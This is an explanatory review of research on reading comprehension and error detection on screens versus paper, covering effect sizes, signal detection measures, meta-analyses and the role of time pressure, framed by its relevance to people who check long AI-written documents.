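# Screen versus Paper: Comprehension and Error Detection in Long Documents

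## What is being compared, and how is it measured?

Research on screen and paper reading compares how people perform when they read the same text on paper and on a screen. Psychologists, ergonomists and education researchers have run such comparisons for about four decades, many of them with university students. The question now matters for people who score long AI-written texts or look for mistakes in them, because they almost always read on a screen. If this makes them less accurate, it affects every judgement they make, and nobody could detect the loss from those judgements alone without a matching set made on paper, which doesn't exist.

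Researchers use the term "screen inferiority" when people perform worse on average on a screen than on paper with the same text and task. Whether this happens, and by how much, depends on the screen, the paper and the task being measured.

### A medium is a bundle

The medium is the surface a person reads from: paper, a computer screen, or a handheld device such as a tablet, e-reader or phone. Changing the medium always changes other reading conditions too. A monitor differs from a printout in how sharp the letters are, the angle of the page, and how readers move through the text and mark it. Readers also bring different habits to a machine on which they answer messages all day, and messages may still arrive while they read. An experiment can therefore only compare one combination of these conditions with another.

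*What impacts success in proofreading?* (Vitello, 2022), a literature review for Cambridge University Press & Assessment, covers 26 proofreading experiments published between 1983 and 2017, and their screen and paper conditions varied considerably. Some of the earliest monitors displayed green or red letters on a dark background. Some experimenters let readers move the paper freely, while others put it in a frame or on a copy holder to match the fixed screen. In four of the earliest experiments, readers marked errors directly on the paper but had to point at the screen, mark the error there or write it on a separate sheet. Most later experimenters removed this difference by having readers call out errors in both conditions. This makes the comparison cleaner but less like real work, since few proofreaders report errors aloud.

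An experimenter can isolate the effect of the display by keeping everything else the same. Leaving each medium its usual tools shows how the two compare in an office, but the experimenter then can't tell which difference between them caused the result.

In *Don't throw away your printed books*, a meta-analysis, Delgado, Vargas and colleagues (2018) statistically pooled the results of 54 comprehension studies. They included only studies in which the content, structure and images were comparable on both media, which ruled out hyperlinks and web navigation but allowed scrolling. Their estimate therefore applies to a plain document moved onto a screen. A rating interface, the on-screen page where a person reads a model's output and records a score, preference or error report, may include a good deal more than a plain document.

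### Comprehension, speed and error detection

Experimenters have measured comprehension, reading speed and error detection. They test comprehension by asking people questions about a text they have read, and they measure speed by recording how much people read in a given time. For error detection, they plant errors in a text and calculate the detection rate, the share of those errors that a reader reports.

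Speed is the least informative of these measures for judging the quality of checking, because a reader can go faster by looking less carefully. Vitello also notes that most experimenters who measured proofreading speed timed the reading, not how quickly people found errors.

Comprehension and error detection are easier to confuse, so an invented passage may help:

> The reservoir opened in 2015 and suplies two towns, Arden and Holt. It first held 40 million litres. In 2018 engineers raised the dam, which doubled its capacity to 60 million litres. Neither town has had a a shortage since.

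Suppose Ana reads this passage and then takes a short test that asks which towns use the reservoir and what the engineers did in 2018. She answers both questions correctly without having noticed the repeated "a". Ben, asked to proofread the passage, corrects "suplies" and deletes the extra "a". He has then fixed every wording error, but he misses the arithmetic error, since twice 40 is 80.

The misspelling and the repeated word are surface errors, visible in the wording. The bad arithmetic is a meaning error, a well-formed statement that is false, illogical or inconsistent with the rest of the text. A reader may even gain a mark on a comprehension test by missing a meaning error. For example, Ana gets her mark for writing "60 million litres" when asked how much the reservoir holds today.

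So a medium could lower comprehension scores without affecting error detection, or the reverse, and it could affect surface errors and meaning errors differently. Each has to be measured separately. Proofreading studies have mostly tested surface errors. According to Vitello, almost all the experimenters planted misspellings, either alone or mixed with errors of grammar, punctuation or formatting. One team planted semantic errors instead, and another replaced words with rhyming ones, such as "fake" for "cake", which readers can detect only from the meaning. Error density ranged from roughly one error in 170 words to one in 15. A reader who finds a mistake in every other line has good reason to keep looking, but someone checking a long and mostly correct report may not.

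### The size of a gap: Hedges' g

Comprehension tests differ in length and difficulty, so a gap of three marks on one test can't be set beside a gap of three marks on another. Hedges' g gets round this by dividing the difference between two group means by the spread of scores within the groups. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, gives the standard version, which for this comparison is

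$$g=\frac{M_{\text{screen}}-M_{\text{paper}}}{SD_{\text{pooled}}}\times\left(1-\frac{3}{4(n_{\text{screen}}+n_{\text{paper}})-9}\right)$$

$$SD_{\text{pooled}}=\sqrt{\frac{(n_{\text{screen}}-1)SD_{\text{screen}}^2+(n_{\text{paper}}-1)SD_{\text{paper}}^2}{n_{\text{screen}}+n_{\text{paper}}-2}}$$

Here M is a group's mean score, SD is its standard deviation and n is its number of readers. The bracketed term in the formula for g corrects for small samples, which tend to exaggerate a difference. It shrinks the result by 2% when each group has 20 readers and has almost no effect when each has hundreds. A negative g means worse performance on the screen.

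Delgado and colleagues found an average effect of g = −0.21 for comprehension. On a test with a standard deviation of 15 points, this means screen readers score about three points lower than paper readers. If scores in both groups follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve with the same spread, the average screen reader is at about the 42nd percentile of paper readers. Under the same assumptions, a randomly chosen paper reader outscores a randomly chosen screen reader about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the two groups scored equally well. The 56% comes from Φ(0.21/√2), where Φ converts a distance on the normal curve into a probability.

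These translations assume that scores follow a bell curve, but real test scores often pile up near the top. In *Not normal*, Perugini, Calignano and Pastore (2026) found in simulations that the probability figure can be badly biased when one group's scores are skewed or more spread out, while the standardised difference was little affected. Their simulated group means were either equal or two of the comparison group's standard deviations apart, far more than 0.21, so we cannot tell from their results how far off the 56% might be. It is best read as an illustration of the size of the gap.

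### Finding more errors, or just reporting more

Readers can raise their detection rate by reporting everything that looks faintly suspicious, a weakness that comprehension scores mostly lack. This also produces false alarms, which are correct passages reported as errors. A study that counts only planted errors does not measure them.

Signal detection theory, which grew up in research on perception, separates the ability to tell errors from correct text from the readiness to report. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, set out the usual measure of ability:

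$$d'=z(\text{hits})-z(\text{false alarms})$$

The hit rate is the detection rate, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct passages that the reader reports as errors. The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 80% becomes 0.84. A d′ of zero means the reader cannot tell errors from correct text.

In a hypothetical report of 200 sentences, 20 contain a planted error. A reader applying a strict standard reports 10 of the 20 errors and also flags 12 of the 180 correct sentences. The hit rate is 50% and the false-alarm rate is 6.7%, so d′ = 0 − (−1.50) = 1.50. The same reader then checks a similar report after hearing that missed errors will be embarrassing, and catches 16 of the 20 errors but flags 46 correct sentences. The rates are now 80% and 25.6%, and d′ = 0.84 − (−0.66) = 1.50. The detection rate rose by 30 percentage points, but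 the reader became no better at telling correct sentences from incorrect ones. Subtracting the false-alarm rate from the hit rate would also wrongly suggest an improvement, because the difference rises from 43 to 54 percentage points.

The same thing can happen in reverse. Stanislaw and Todorov describe factory inspectors who catch fewer faulty items as a shift wears on. Usually the inspectors can still spot faults as well as before but have become less willing to reject items, so remedies meant to help them spot faults would fail. Reading on a screen might have a similar effect. If marking an error takes three clicks instead of a stroke of the pen, readers may leave doubtful cases unmarked, which would lower their detection rate even though they noticed just as much.

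d′ has its own difficulties. It is independent of the readiness to report only if the impressions made by errors and by correct passages both follow normal curves with equal spread, and simple yes-or-no reports do not allow a researcher to check this. It also breaks down at the extremes, because z is infinite at 0% and 100%. That is a live problem with few planted errors, and one of the experiments in Vitello's review used only five per text. A common repair adds 0.5 to the counts of hits and false alarms and 1 to the numbers of faulty and correct passages, so that five out of five becomes 5.5 out of 6, or 92%.

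Another problem is that running text is not divided into passages, so researchers have to choose the unit to count. If the invented report is counted by words, with 20 wrong words and about 3,600 right ones, d′ is 2.71 for the strict reading and 3.07 for the lenient one, so the reader now seems to have improved. For long documents, the raw counts of hits and false alarms are therefore useful alongside any d′.

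### Who reads what, and how far a result travels

In a between-participants design, some people read on paper and others on a screen. In a within-participants design, each person reads on both, with a different text each time, and the experimenter varies the order so that practice and fatigue do not affect results for only one medium.

The attraction of the within-participants design is precision. People differ enormously in how well they read, and comparing each person with himself or herself removes much of that variation. Lakens gives the standard deviation of the difference scores as

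$$S_{\text{diff}}=\sqrt{SD_1^2+SD_2^2-2r\,SD_1SD_2}$$

where r is the correlation between a person's two scores. The more closely the scores go together, the smaller the spread. A little arithmetic shows what this is worth. Suppose the true gap is 0.21 standard deviations and a researcher wants an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, the conventional minimum. Separate groups would need about 360 readers each. If r is 0.70, about 110 people who read on both media would do. Most of the proofreading experiments that Vitello reviews had around 20 readers per condition. With separate groups of that size, the gap would have to be near 0.9 standard deviations to give the same chance, so a non-significant result from such a study is weak evidence that the media are equal.

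Delgado and colleagues pooled the two designs separately. None of the within-participants studies reported the correlation r, so the team assumed 0.70 for all of them. Trying values from 0.10 to 0.90 hardly changed the average.

Any such average comes with two intervals, which readers easily mix up. The 95% confidence interval around −0.21 runs from −0.28 to −0.14. It expresses how precisely the researchers have pinned down the average. As *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis* stresses, it carries no information about how widely the effect varies from study to study. For that one needs the prediction interval, the range in which the true effect of a new, comparable study should fall 95% of the time. *When should meta-analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* gives the usual formula:

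$$\hat\mu\pm t_{k-2}\sqrt{\hat\tau^2+SE(\hat\mu)^2}$$

Here μ̂ is the average effect, SE is its standard error, τ̂ is the estimated standard deviation of the true effects across studies, and t is a multiplier close to 2 when the number of effects, k, is large. Adding more studies will shrink the standard error towards zero but will not shrink τ, because the true effects really do vary.

For comprehension, the prediction interval runs from −0.56 to 0.14. The average person reading on screen would score at the 29th percentile of paper readers at the lower end, and at the 56th, slightly ahead of the average paper reader, at the upper end. The interval implies a τ of about 0.17. If true effects are normally distributed, as the interval assumes, people would do no worse on screen in roughly one comparable setting in nine. We can therefore be confident that screens are worse on average and still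 not know whether they are worse for a particular task.

Moderators are features of studies with which the size of the effect varies. To look for them, Delgado and colleagues grouped their comparisons by such features (texts under 1,000 words against longer ones, for instance) and tested whether the average g differed between the groups. A feature is an established moderator only if that difference is significant. They found a significant paper advantage over computers and no significant advantage over handheld devices, but the two averages did not differ significantly, so device type is not an established moderator.

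Another problem with sorting studies is that they differ in many ways at once. Those with a time limit may also have had harder texts. A single experiment avoids this if it has one group of readers for every combination of factors. Suppose that readers without a time limit average 70 on paper and 69 on screen, and that readers with one average 66 and 60. The gap grows from one point to six, and if the experimenter assigned readers to the four groups at random, the time limit widened it. Vitello found that most proofreading experimenters had not tested their suspected moderators this way. Many changed a feature on only one medium, or compared readers in one experiment with readers in an earlier one.

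## How much better do people understand text on paper?

Most pooled estimates put paper's advantage in comprehension at between 0.1 and 0.25 standard deviations. The newest analysis, *Decoding digital reading* (Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger, 2026), compared paper with several digital devices. When readers did not have to scroll, it found no reliable difference for any device, with gaps of 0.03 to 0.12 standard deviations.

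The 2026 study is a network meta-analysis, which lets researchers compare devices that few experimenters have tested against each other. If some studies compare tablets with paper and others compare computers with paper, subtracting one result from the other gives an indirect estimate for tablets against computers. This estimate is valid only if the two groups of studies are alike in other ways, such as the difficulty of their texts. The finding of "no reliable difference" also doesn't rule out a small real one. An earlier team found a statistically significant gap of 0.11 on tablets and e-readers, which falls within the 2026 range. How much the 2026 result should change readers' views depends on how reliable the earlier estimates are.

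### The −0.21 estimate

Delgado and colleagues calculated their average of −0.21 from 54 studies dating from 2000 to 2017. The studies had 171,055 participants, but four large ones supplied 165,778 of them, or 97%. The other 50 had about 5,300 in total, or roughly 105 each.

In a simple average over all readers, those four studies would swamp the rest. A random-effects meta-analysis, the kind that Delgado and colleagues ran, instead weights each comparison by

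$$w_i=\frac{1}{v_i+\tau^2}$$

where v is the comparison's own sampling variance and τ is again the spread of the true effects. With τ at about 0.17, a comparison with 20 readers per group gets a weight of about 8, and one with 20,000 per group gets about 34. A thousand times as many readers count for only four or five times as much, because even a perfectly measured effect is just one draw from a range of true effects. When the team left out the four large studies, the average barely moved, to −0.22.

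Of the 54 studies, 38 used separate groups of readers and yielded 56 comparisons after the team removed two outliers. In the other 16, each person read on both media, which yielded 18 comparisons. Both sets averaged −0.21, although the second estimate is less precise, with a confidence interval from −0.37 to −0.06. The agreement adds some support for the result because the two designs have different weaknesses. Separate groups may differ in reading skill by chance, while people who read on both media may tire or learn what questions to expect.

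The prediction interval of −0.56 to 0.14 matters more than the average to anyone choosing a medium for a particular job. It implies that about one new setting in seven would have a gap of more than 0.4 in favour of paper, roughly twice the average, and nearly a quarter would have a gap smaller than 0.1 in either direction. These odds only hold for settings that resemble the experiments, in which students read a text and take a test. The true gap could easily lie outside the interval in an office where specialists spend an afternoon on a long report.

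The 0.21 gap can be compared with a year's growth in children's reading comprehension, but the result depends almost entirely on the child's age, and the comparison doesn't help with adults. Delgado and colleagues point out that comprehension grows by about 0.32 standard deviations a year in elementary school, which makes the gap worth two-thirds of a year. But 0.32 is an average, and yearly growth falls from 0.55 in first grade to 0.08 in sixth. The gap therefore equals less than five months of growth in first grade and more than two and a half years in sixth.

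### Informational text, devices and dates

The average gap varies with the kind of text. Delgado and colleagues found a gap of −0.27 for informational texts, −0.30 in studies that mixed informational and narrative texts, and 0.01 for narrative texts alone. For reports, manuals and articles, −0.27 is therefore the better starting point. A gap of that size would put the average person reading on a screen at about the 39th percentile of paper readers.

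Only seven comparisons used narrative texts alone, and their confidence interval runs from −0.20 to 0.20, so a modest gap for stories is still possible. Among the experiments in the dataset that varied both genre and medium, one found that paper helped only with informational texts, and two found no such pattern. Later meta-analyses give more support for a genre difference. Education Week (2019) reported that Virginia Clinton's meta-analysis of that year found a paper advantage for expository texts, which explain or inform, but no significant advantage for narratives. Schwabe and colleagues (2022) pooled only studies of narrative reading and found similar comprehension on both media.

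The gap was −0.23 for computers and −0.12 for handheld devices. Only 14 of the comparisons involved handheld devices, which is too few to tell whether tablets replace paper better than monitors do.

More surprisingly, the gap grew by about 0.01 with each publication year, or 0.17 over the whole period, even though displays were getting sharper and readers more used to them. Delgado and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that the problem will fade as people gain experience. They admit that publication year is a crude stand-in for a generation of readers, since research methods changed over the same years.

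The claim that year explains 64% of the variation between studies looks too strong. The slope rounds to 0.01, so it must be below 0.015. Even if the studies had been spread evenly over the period, a slope that small could explain only about a fifth of the variance implied by a τ of 0.17. The slope is a safer guide than the percentage, but newer studies of tablets and e-readers, from 2012 to 2022, showed no trend in the gap.

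### Other meta-analyses

That last result comes from *Reading comprehension on handheld devices vs. on paper*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Salmerón, Altamura and colleagues. The table lists it alongside the three broader meta-analyses.

| Meta-analysis | What the researchers included | Number pooled | Estimate | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delgado and colleagues | Computers and handheld devices; plain texts comparable on both media; typical readers; reports in English, 2000–2017, published or not | 56 effects between participants, 18 within | −0.21 between, −0.21 within | Three studies shared with older meta-analyses of school tests |
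| Kong and colleagues (2018) | Studies from 2000–2016, including second-language readers, perceived comprehension and some proofreading | 17 studies | −0.21 | Period falls inside that of Delgado and colleagues |
| Clinton (2019) | Studies published in English; no readers with learning disabilities or visual impairments | 29 studies | −0.25 | Probably large, since it appeared a year after Delgado and colleagues |
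| Salmerón and colleagues | Tablets and e-readers only; reports in five languages, from 2010 on, published or not | 38 effects between participants, 21 within | −0.11 between, −0.10 within | About half of its 49 studies had appeared in earlier reviews |

The match between Delgado's estimate and Kong's is less meaningful than it seems, because Kong and colleagues pooled comprehension tests with readers' own sense of how well they had understood and with some proofreading tasks. Their −0.21 therefore does not estimate comprehension or error detection alone. They also found no significant moderators, which is unsurprising with 17 studies.

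In Clinton's analysis, which focuses more closely on comprehension, the paper advantage was significant both for what a text states outright and for what readers have to infer. Education Week also reported similar results for adults and children, but by Salmerón and colleagues' count, that comparison rests on only seven studies of children.

The blog post *Is Comprehension Better with Digital Text?* (Shanahan, 2018, updated 2024) lists seven meta-analyses published since it first appeared. All but one concluded that people understand less on screens, and the exception, by Schwabe and colleagues, covered only narrative texts. Shanahan, a literacy researcher, now regards the gap as certain, but says that it is not especially large and that some individual studies contradict it. The meta-analyses are not fully independent, because several pooled many of the same experiments, and any flaw those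 experiments share will affect each average that includes them.

No single figure for the paper advantage covers all the populations studied. Older meta-analyses of school tests found little or no advantage. According to Delgado and colleagues, Wang and colleagues (2007) found a paper advantage of 0.08 in reading, and Kingston (2008) found no effect of the medium on reading scores. Delgado and colleagues used only three of the studies from those two meta-analyses, because the others did not meet their inclusion criteria. Öztop and Nayci (2021) pooled 12 studies with Turkish texts and found much larger gaps in favor of paper, −0.84 in fourth grade and about −0.40 in fifth and sixth.

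### Are tablets and e-readers better than computers?

Salmerón and colleagues describe the gap between paper and handheld devices as about half the size of the one that earlier researchers found mostly with computers. Their between-participants estimate is −0.113 (confidence interval −0.215 to −0.012), compared with Delgado's −0.23 for computers. The difference is 0.12, with a standard error of about 0.07, which would fall just short of conventional significance if the two sets of studies were independent. Handheld devices may well be better than computers, but "half the size" comes from comparing two uncertain averages.

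It is also an average over very different groups. The gap was −0.23 for undergraduates, close to the −0.28 that Delgado and colleagues found for undergraduates across all devices. Schoolchildren did slightly better on the handheld device, at 0.06. If these figures are right, a tablet does little to close the gap for the age group that most resembles working adults. Salmerón and colleagues suspect that the setting matters too, because the gap was −0.23 when people read alone with an experimenter and absent when they read in groups. School studies usually take place in classrooms, where noise and interruptions may disrupt concentration on either medium. The dataset was too small to separate the effects of age and setting.

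The estimate also depends on the team's decision to remove two outlying comparisons before averaging. With both restored, the gap shrinks to −0.07 and is no longer significant. Even without them, the prediction interval runs from −0.49 to 0.26, which implies that people reading on screens would understand the text at least as well as people reading on paper in roughly a quarter of comparable settings.

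The within-participants studies look much more consistent. Salmerón and colleagues found no sign that the true effect varied among them, whereas Delgado and colleagues' prediction interval for such studies ran from −0.90 to 0.47. Part of this difference may come from the correlation that each team had to assume between a person's two scores, which was 0.70 for Delgado and colleagues but 0.104 for Salmerón and colleagues. The lower value makes each study look noisier. At 0.104, chance alone should have given a value of about 20 on Cochran's Q, the usual measure of how far results scatter. The actual value was 7.3, so the results scattered less than expected from chance alone.

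The correlation between two comprehension scores from the same person is surely higher than 0.104. If it were near 0.70, the results would vary between studies about as much as chance predicts, and the studies would still look consistent. If it were well above 0.70, the results would vary by more than chance predicts, which the published analysis did not detect.

On handheld devices, the gap was −0.08 for expository texts and −0.21 for narratives. This is the reverse of Delgado's pattern, although the difference between genres was not significant. The paper advantage for informational text is therefore better established for computers than for tablets.

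### Missing studies, and the people and tests behind the average

A meta-analysis averages only the studies its team finds, so the average will be too large if researchers publish striking results and leave null ones unpublished. Delgado and colleagues ran three checks for this.

One was the fail-safe N, the number of missing null results it would take to make the average statistically insignificant. It was 1,727, far above the usual threshold of 290. For most practical purposes, though, the size of the gap matters more than its significance, and just 56 missing null comparisons would halve the average to about −0.1 if all comparisons were weighted equally.

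They also ran Egger's test, which checks whether small, imprecise studies tend to report larger effects, and found no such tendency (p = .39). This is only mildly reassuring, because the test often misses real bias when true effects vary a lot, as they do here. The average effect is nearly the same with and without the four giant studies, which is better evidence against bias because bias usually inflates the results of small studies most.

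Published studies averaged −0.22 and unpublished ones −0.19, a difference easily explained by chance. But the unpublished studies were mainly theses and conference papers, so they would not include experiments abandoned after a dull result. Ten more studies met the inclusion criteria but supplied no usable statistics, and their results could point in either direction.

For handheld devices, Salmerón and colleagues' plot of effects against precision looked asymmetric, a possible sign of missing studies, but the formal test was again not significant. Selective publication is unlikely to explain the entire gap, though it could explain part of it. When the estimate is only 0.11, even a small bias would make up a large share of it.

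A bigger problem with applying the average to working adults is that most of the evidence comes from college students, as *Is digital text a good idea for reading instruction?* (Shanahan, 2023) acknowledges. Of the between-participants effects that Delgado and colleagues analysed, 36 came from undergraduates and three from graduates or professionals, too few to estimate an average for that group. Salmerón and colleagues had only three between-participants comparisons involving people who weren't students. These experiments can't show whether experienced editors and analysts have learned to read carefully on a screen or to skim on one.

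The tests are narrow too. Among the between-participants comparisons on handheld devices, 31 used closed questions, such as multiple choice or true/false, and four used open ones. Salmerón and colleagues warn that people may treat a multiple-choice test as a puzzle to solve, and so read differently. Few of these experiments measured how well people can summarise a report or judge whether its argument is coherent.

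Most of the tests also rely on memory. The gap was −0.26 in the 33 of Delgado's comparisons where readers could not go back to the text while answering, and −0.18 in the 16 where they could. The difference is not significant, but the smaller gap comes from conditions closer to ordinary work. People judging a document, including one written by an AI system, normally have it open while they answer questions about it.

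### Experiments that did not find the gap

Clinton-Lisell, who published one of these estimates in a 2019 meta-analysis as Virginia Clinton, now doubts how widely it applies. In Tech & Learning's *The Screen Inferiority Effect*, she said that several of her later experiments had not shown the effect, and added, "I am honestly skeptical of my own meta-analysis's generalizability." She had not set out to defend paper. According to The Hechinger Report's *Evidence increases for reading on paper instead of screens*, she prefers to read on a screen, and the theories she learned in graduate school predicted no difference.

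She did not name the experiments in the interview. Her publication list, on the University of North Dakota's *Virginia Clinton-Lisell* page, has three later papers on reading medium, covering interest, mind wandering and misinformation. An early version of the paper on interest, *Reading Medium and Interest* (Clinton, 2020), describes an experiment that did not find the gap. Clinton randomly assigned 206 undergraduates to read an excerpt from a sociology textbook on an iPad or on paper, then gave them ten multiple-choice questions. The medium had no significant main effect on their scores. The students' interest in the text predicted their scores on the screen but not reliably on paper.

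One coefficient in that experiment is easy to misread. In the model that included this link with interest, the estimate for the screen was −1.20 with p = .06, which looks like a near miss in favour of paper. The model predicts the log-odds of a correct answer, the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Because the effect of the medium depends on interest, −1.20 seems to describe a reader whose interest rating is zero, and the average rating was about 4.4. At that average the estimate becomes −1.20 + 0.32 × 4.36, or about +0.2, a slight advantage for the screen. It would lift a reader from 60% correct to about 65%. (This assumes that Clinton entered the ratings as they stood, without subtracting the mean. The model's very low intercept suggests that she did.)

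The results show no sign of a paper advantage, but the experiment was too small to rule one out. With 103 readers on each medium, a simple comparison would detect a true gap of 0.21 about a third of the time, and a gap of 0.11, the better guess for an iPad, about one time in eight. Three experiments of this size would all miss a gap of 0.21 about 30% of the time, and a gap of 0.11 nearly 70% of the time. A run of null results like hers is therefore some evidence against a gap of 0.21, but very little against a gap of 0.11.

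*Children's reading outcomes in digital and print mediums*, a systematic review by Hare and colleagues, concluded that most studies of children find no difference between print and digital reading. This seems to contradict the meta-analyses, but the same arithmetic helps explain it. If the true gap were 0.21, a study with 50 children in each group would miss it about four times in five. Counting the studies that found a difference would then make a real effect look like a minority result.

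Salmerón and colleagues defend the effect on similar grounds. They accept that few of the individual comparisons in their dataset reached significance, but say that the significant ones consistently favoured paper. If the medium made no difference, some should favour the screen. This is a good argument, but their removal of outliers weakens it. Restoring the two between-participants outliers moves the average towards zero, so on balance those comparisons must have strongly favoured the screen, and removing them makes the results look more consistent.

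Their other argument is harder to dismiss because it rests on the only two comparisons in the dataset that used large, representative samples and a standardised test. Both comparisons, one with American fourth graders and the other with eighth graders, found a significant advantage for paper. Tuechler and Cain also found a small but significant advantage for print in an experiment with young readers (*Effects of Medium, Text Structure and Participant Characteristics on Reading Comprehension*). These results are the best available evidence that the gap is not an accident of small studies, though all of them come from children.

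Both teams add that a small loss may build up over years of daily reading. This is plausible for children who are still learning to read, but single-session experiments cannot test it. The long-run evidence that Salmerón and colleagues cite is correlational. In a 2018 international survey, students who used tablets in class scored 21 points lower in reading than others, after the analysts adjusted for family background, school type and country. Schools may give tablets to weaker readers, and the association was positive where only the teacher used the tablet.

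For adults who read one document at a time, the size of the loss in a single sitting matters more, and the existing experiments are too small to measure it well. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.11 standard deviations between separate groups, an experiment would need about 1,300 readers on each medium, more than twelve times as many as Clinton had.

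## Does time pressure widen the gap, and why?

Time limits probably widen paper's advantage in comprehension, but experimental results differ on when the gap appears. The idea comes mainly from Ackerman and Lauterman's *Taking reading comprehension exams on screen or on paper?* (2012). Engineering students read expository texts of 1,000 to 1,200 words, either on a computer or on paper. After each text, they predicted their score and then took a multiple-choice test. Some had seven minutes per text, while others read at their own pace. Under the time limit, students who read on screen scored lower than those who read on paper and overestimated their scores by more. Ackerman and Lauterman found no difference in scores when students set their own pace.

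The seven-minute limit is mild. In an earlier experiment with the same texts, students who chose their own pace took 9.6 minutes on average, so the limit is about a quarter shorter than that.

In a second experiment, each student read under a known time limit, without a limit, and in a condition where the experimenters stopped the reading without warning after the same number of minutes as under the known limit. When the interruption came as a surprise, the medium made no difference. If glare or clumsy scrolling made screens harder to read, students should have learned less from the screen here too, because they had read for as long as they did under the known limit. Students who preferred paper and read on it scored higher when they knew about the limit in advance, but students who read on screen did not, whichever medium they preferred. The gap under time pressure therefore seems to have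 arisen because some paper readers adapted to the deadline and screen readers didn't.

### An earlier result that points the other way

Ackerman and Goldsmith (2011), in *Metacognitive Regulation of Text Learning*, found the opposite pattern among students at the University of Haifa, where the gap appeared only without a seven-minute limit on each text. The 70 students who had that limit averaged 61.0% on screen and 60.7% on paper. Another 74 students, who could divide a loose 90-minute allowance among six texts as they liked, averaged 63.2% on screen and 72.3% on paper, a gap of 0.79 standard deviations.

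Screen readers in the self-paced experiment stopped slightly sooner than paper readers, after 9.1 minutes per text compared with 10.0, although the difference was not quite significant (p = .08). Stopping sooner can explain only part of the nine-point gap. Self-paced paper readers scored 11.6 points higher than paper readers limited to seven minutes, or nearly four points for each extra minute. At that rate, another 0.9 minutes would have raised screen readers' scores by about 3.5 points. They must also have gained less from the extra minutes they did use.

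These results are hard to reconcile with the 2012 ones. *Overcoming Screen Inferiority in Text Learning* (Lauterman and Ackerman, 2013) notes that the Haifa students strongly preferred paper, while the engineering students preferred it only moderately. That may be why the Haifa students did worse on screen at their own pace and the engineering students didn't. But preference doesn't explain why the Haifa students on screen kept up with those on paper even though they also knew about the seven-minute limit in advance.

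Chance may be part of the answer. With 35 readers on each medium, the margin of error on a gap is nearly half a standard deviation in either direction, so a modest loss on screen could go undetected. Ackerman and Goldsmith also compared time conditions across two separate experiments, assigning students at random to a medium but not to a time limit.

### Timed and self-paced studies compared

Delgado and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a much larger set of studies. Among their between-participants comparisons, the average gap was −0.26 in the 27 with a time limit and −0.09 (confidence interval −0.22 to 0.05) in the 20 with self-paced reading. The difference was significant (p = .04), making time limits one of the few established moderators. However, the self-paced interval includes the overall estimate of −0.21, so self-paced readers may still do worse on a screen.

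The size of the moderating effect is very uncertain. Based on the two confidence intervals, the true difference between timed and self-paced studies could be anything from almost zero to about 0.33. Time limits explained 5% of the variance between studies, compared with 31% for genre. Delgado and colleagues also tested 14 features in all. If none of them mattered and the tests were independent, at least one would have a p-value below .05 about half the time. However, they had a reason to test time limits from the start, because they wanted to learn whether the 2012 result held more widely.

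The timed studies may have differed from the self-paced ones in other ways, such as using tests that resembled school exams, and only an experiment that assigns time limits at random can rule this out. Studies labeled "limited" also had deadlines ranging from tight to generous. Ackerman and Goldsmith's 90-minute allowance, for example, could reasonably be classed as either timed or self-paced.

Delgado and Salmerón (2021), in *The inattentive on-screen reading*, avoided these problems by allocating 140 undergraduates to four groups: paper or screen, with or without time pressure. They measured how often the students' minds wandered during reading, what scores the students predicted for themselves, and how much they understood. Screen readers under time pressure understood less than each of the other three groups. Without time pressure, comprehension was similar on both media. This is the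 best replication so far of the pattern that Ackerman and Lauterman found, although the two teams had worked together before, when Delgado, Salmerón and Ackerman wrote the 2018 meta-analysis with Vargas.

An experiment with 35 readers in each of four groups can't measure the effect of time pressure precisely. It has an 80% chance of detecting the effect only if the time limit widens the gap between screen and paper by about 0.95 standard deviations. Detecting the 0.17 found across studies would take roughly 1,100 readers per group. Small experiments that reach significance therefore tend to exaggerate the effect, and the difference between timed and self-paced studies is a safer guide to its size than any one of them. This guide works only for comprehension, since timed proofreading experiments have not found a matching screen deficit.

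### The shallow-reading explanation

Ackerman and several of her colleagues think that people unintentionally read less thoroughly on a screen. Ackerman and Goldsmith start from a standard model of studying, in which readers set a target, keep estimating how much they have learned, and stop when the estimate reaches the target. Suppose two people both aim to know 75% of a text, but one overestimates her knowledge by 5 points and the other by 10. The first will stop when she knows 70% and the second when he knows 65%, each believing they have reached 75%.

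Habit would explain why the error is larger on a screen. People use screens for messages, posts and other quick exchanges, so they may read a long article there the same way. A deadline, or a hint that the task doesn't matter much, makes quick reading seem reasonable. Readers then skim, or fail to concentrate harder when time is short. If they also think they have understood the text as well as usual, they have no reason to reread it.

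This account fits both conflicting results, because it holds that people reading on screen stop too early when they set their own pace and fail to adapt when they have a deadline. That flexibility is also a weakness, since nobody could have used the account to predict that the gap would appear without a time limit in Haifa but only with one among the engineers.

A bolder version, the shallowing hypothesis, is that years of quick digital exchanges make people less able to concentrate on demanding material. Delgado and colleagues cite studies in which adolescents who used more digital media had poorer reading comprehension. These findings are correlational, and weaker readers may simply prefer to spend their time on things other than reading. By contrast, if the screen is only a cue for quick reading, changing the task should be enough to remove the loss in comprehension.

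Sidi, Shpigelman and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding metacognitive inferiority on screen by exposing cues for depth of processing*, tested this with difficult logic problems. The problems averaged 77 words, so nobody had to scroll or keep their place. According to Delgado and colleagues, people did worse on screen under time pressure but not with a loose time limit. They also did worse on screen without time pressure if the experimenters described the task as preliminary. Describing it as central removed the gap, even under time pressure. Because the description changed the results without changing the display, this is some of the best evidence that the screen works as a cue. However, solving a short logic problem is a different task from understanding a report.

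Lauterman and Ackerman tried to remove the gap in text comprehension with 80 engineering students. Half of them read six texts for seven minutes each and took a test straight after each one. On the first two texts, screen readers scored lower than paper readers, by nearly 0.9 standard deviations assuming equal group sizes. By the last two texts, after less than an hour of reading, the gap was gone because scores had risen on screen and stayed about the same on paper. This suggests that the students could read carefully on a screen once they knew what the test demanded, which is hard to reconcile with a lasting loss of ability.

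It also makes the laboratory results harder to apply to regular work. Most experiments test people who are new to the task, when the gap may be largest. Six texts are too few to show whether someone who has answered the same kind of question about hundreds of documents would have no gap or would have drifted back into skimming.

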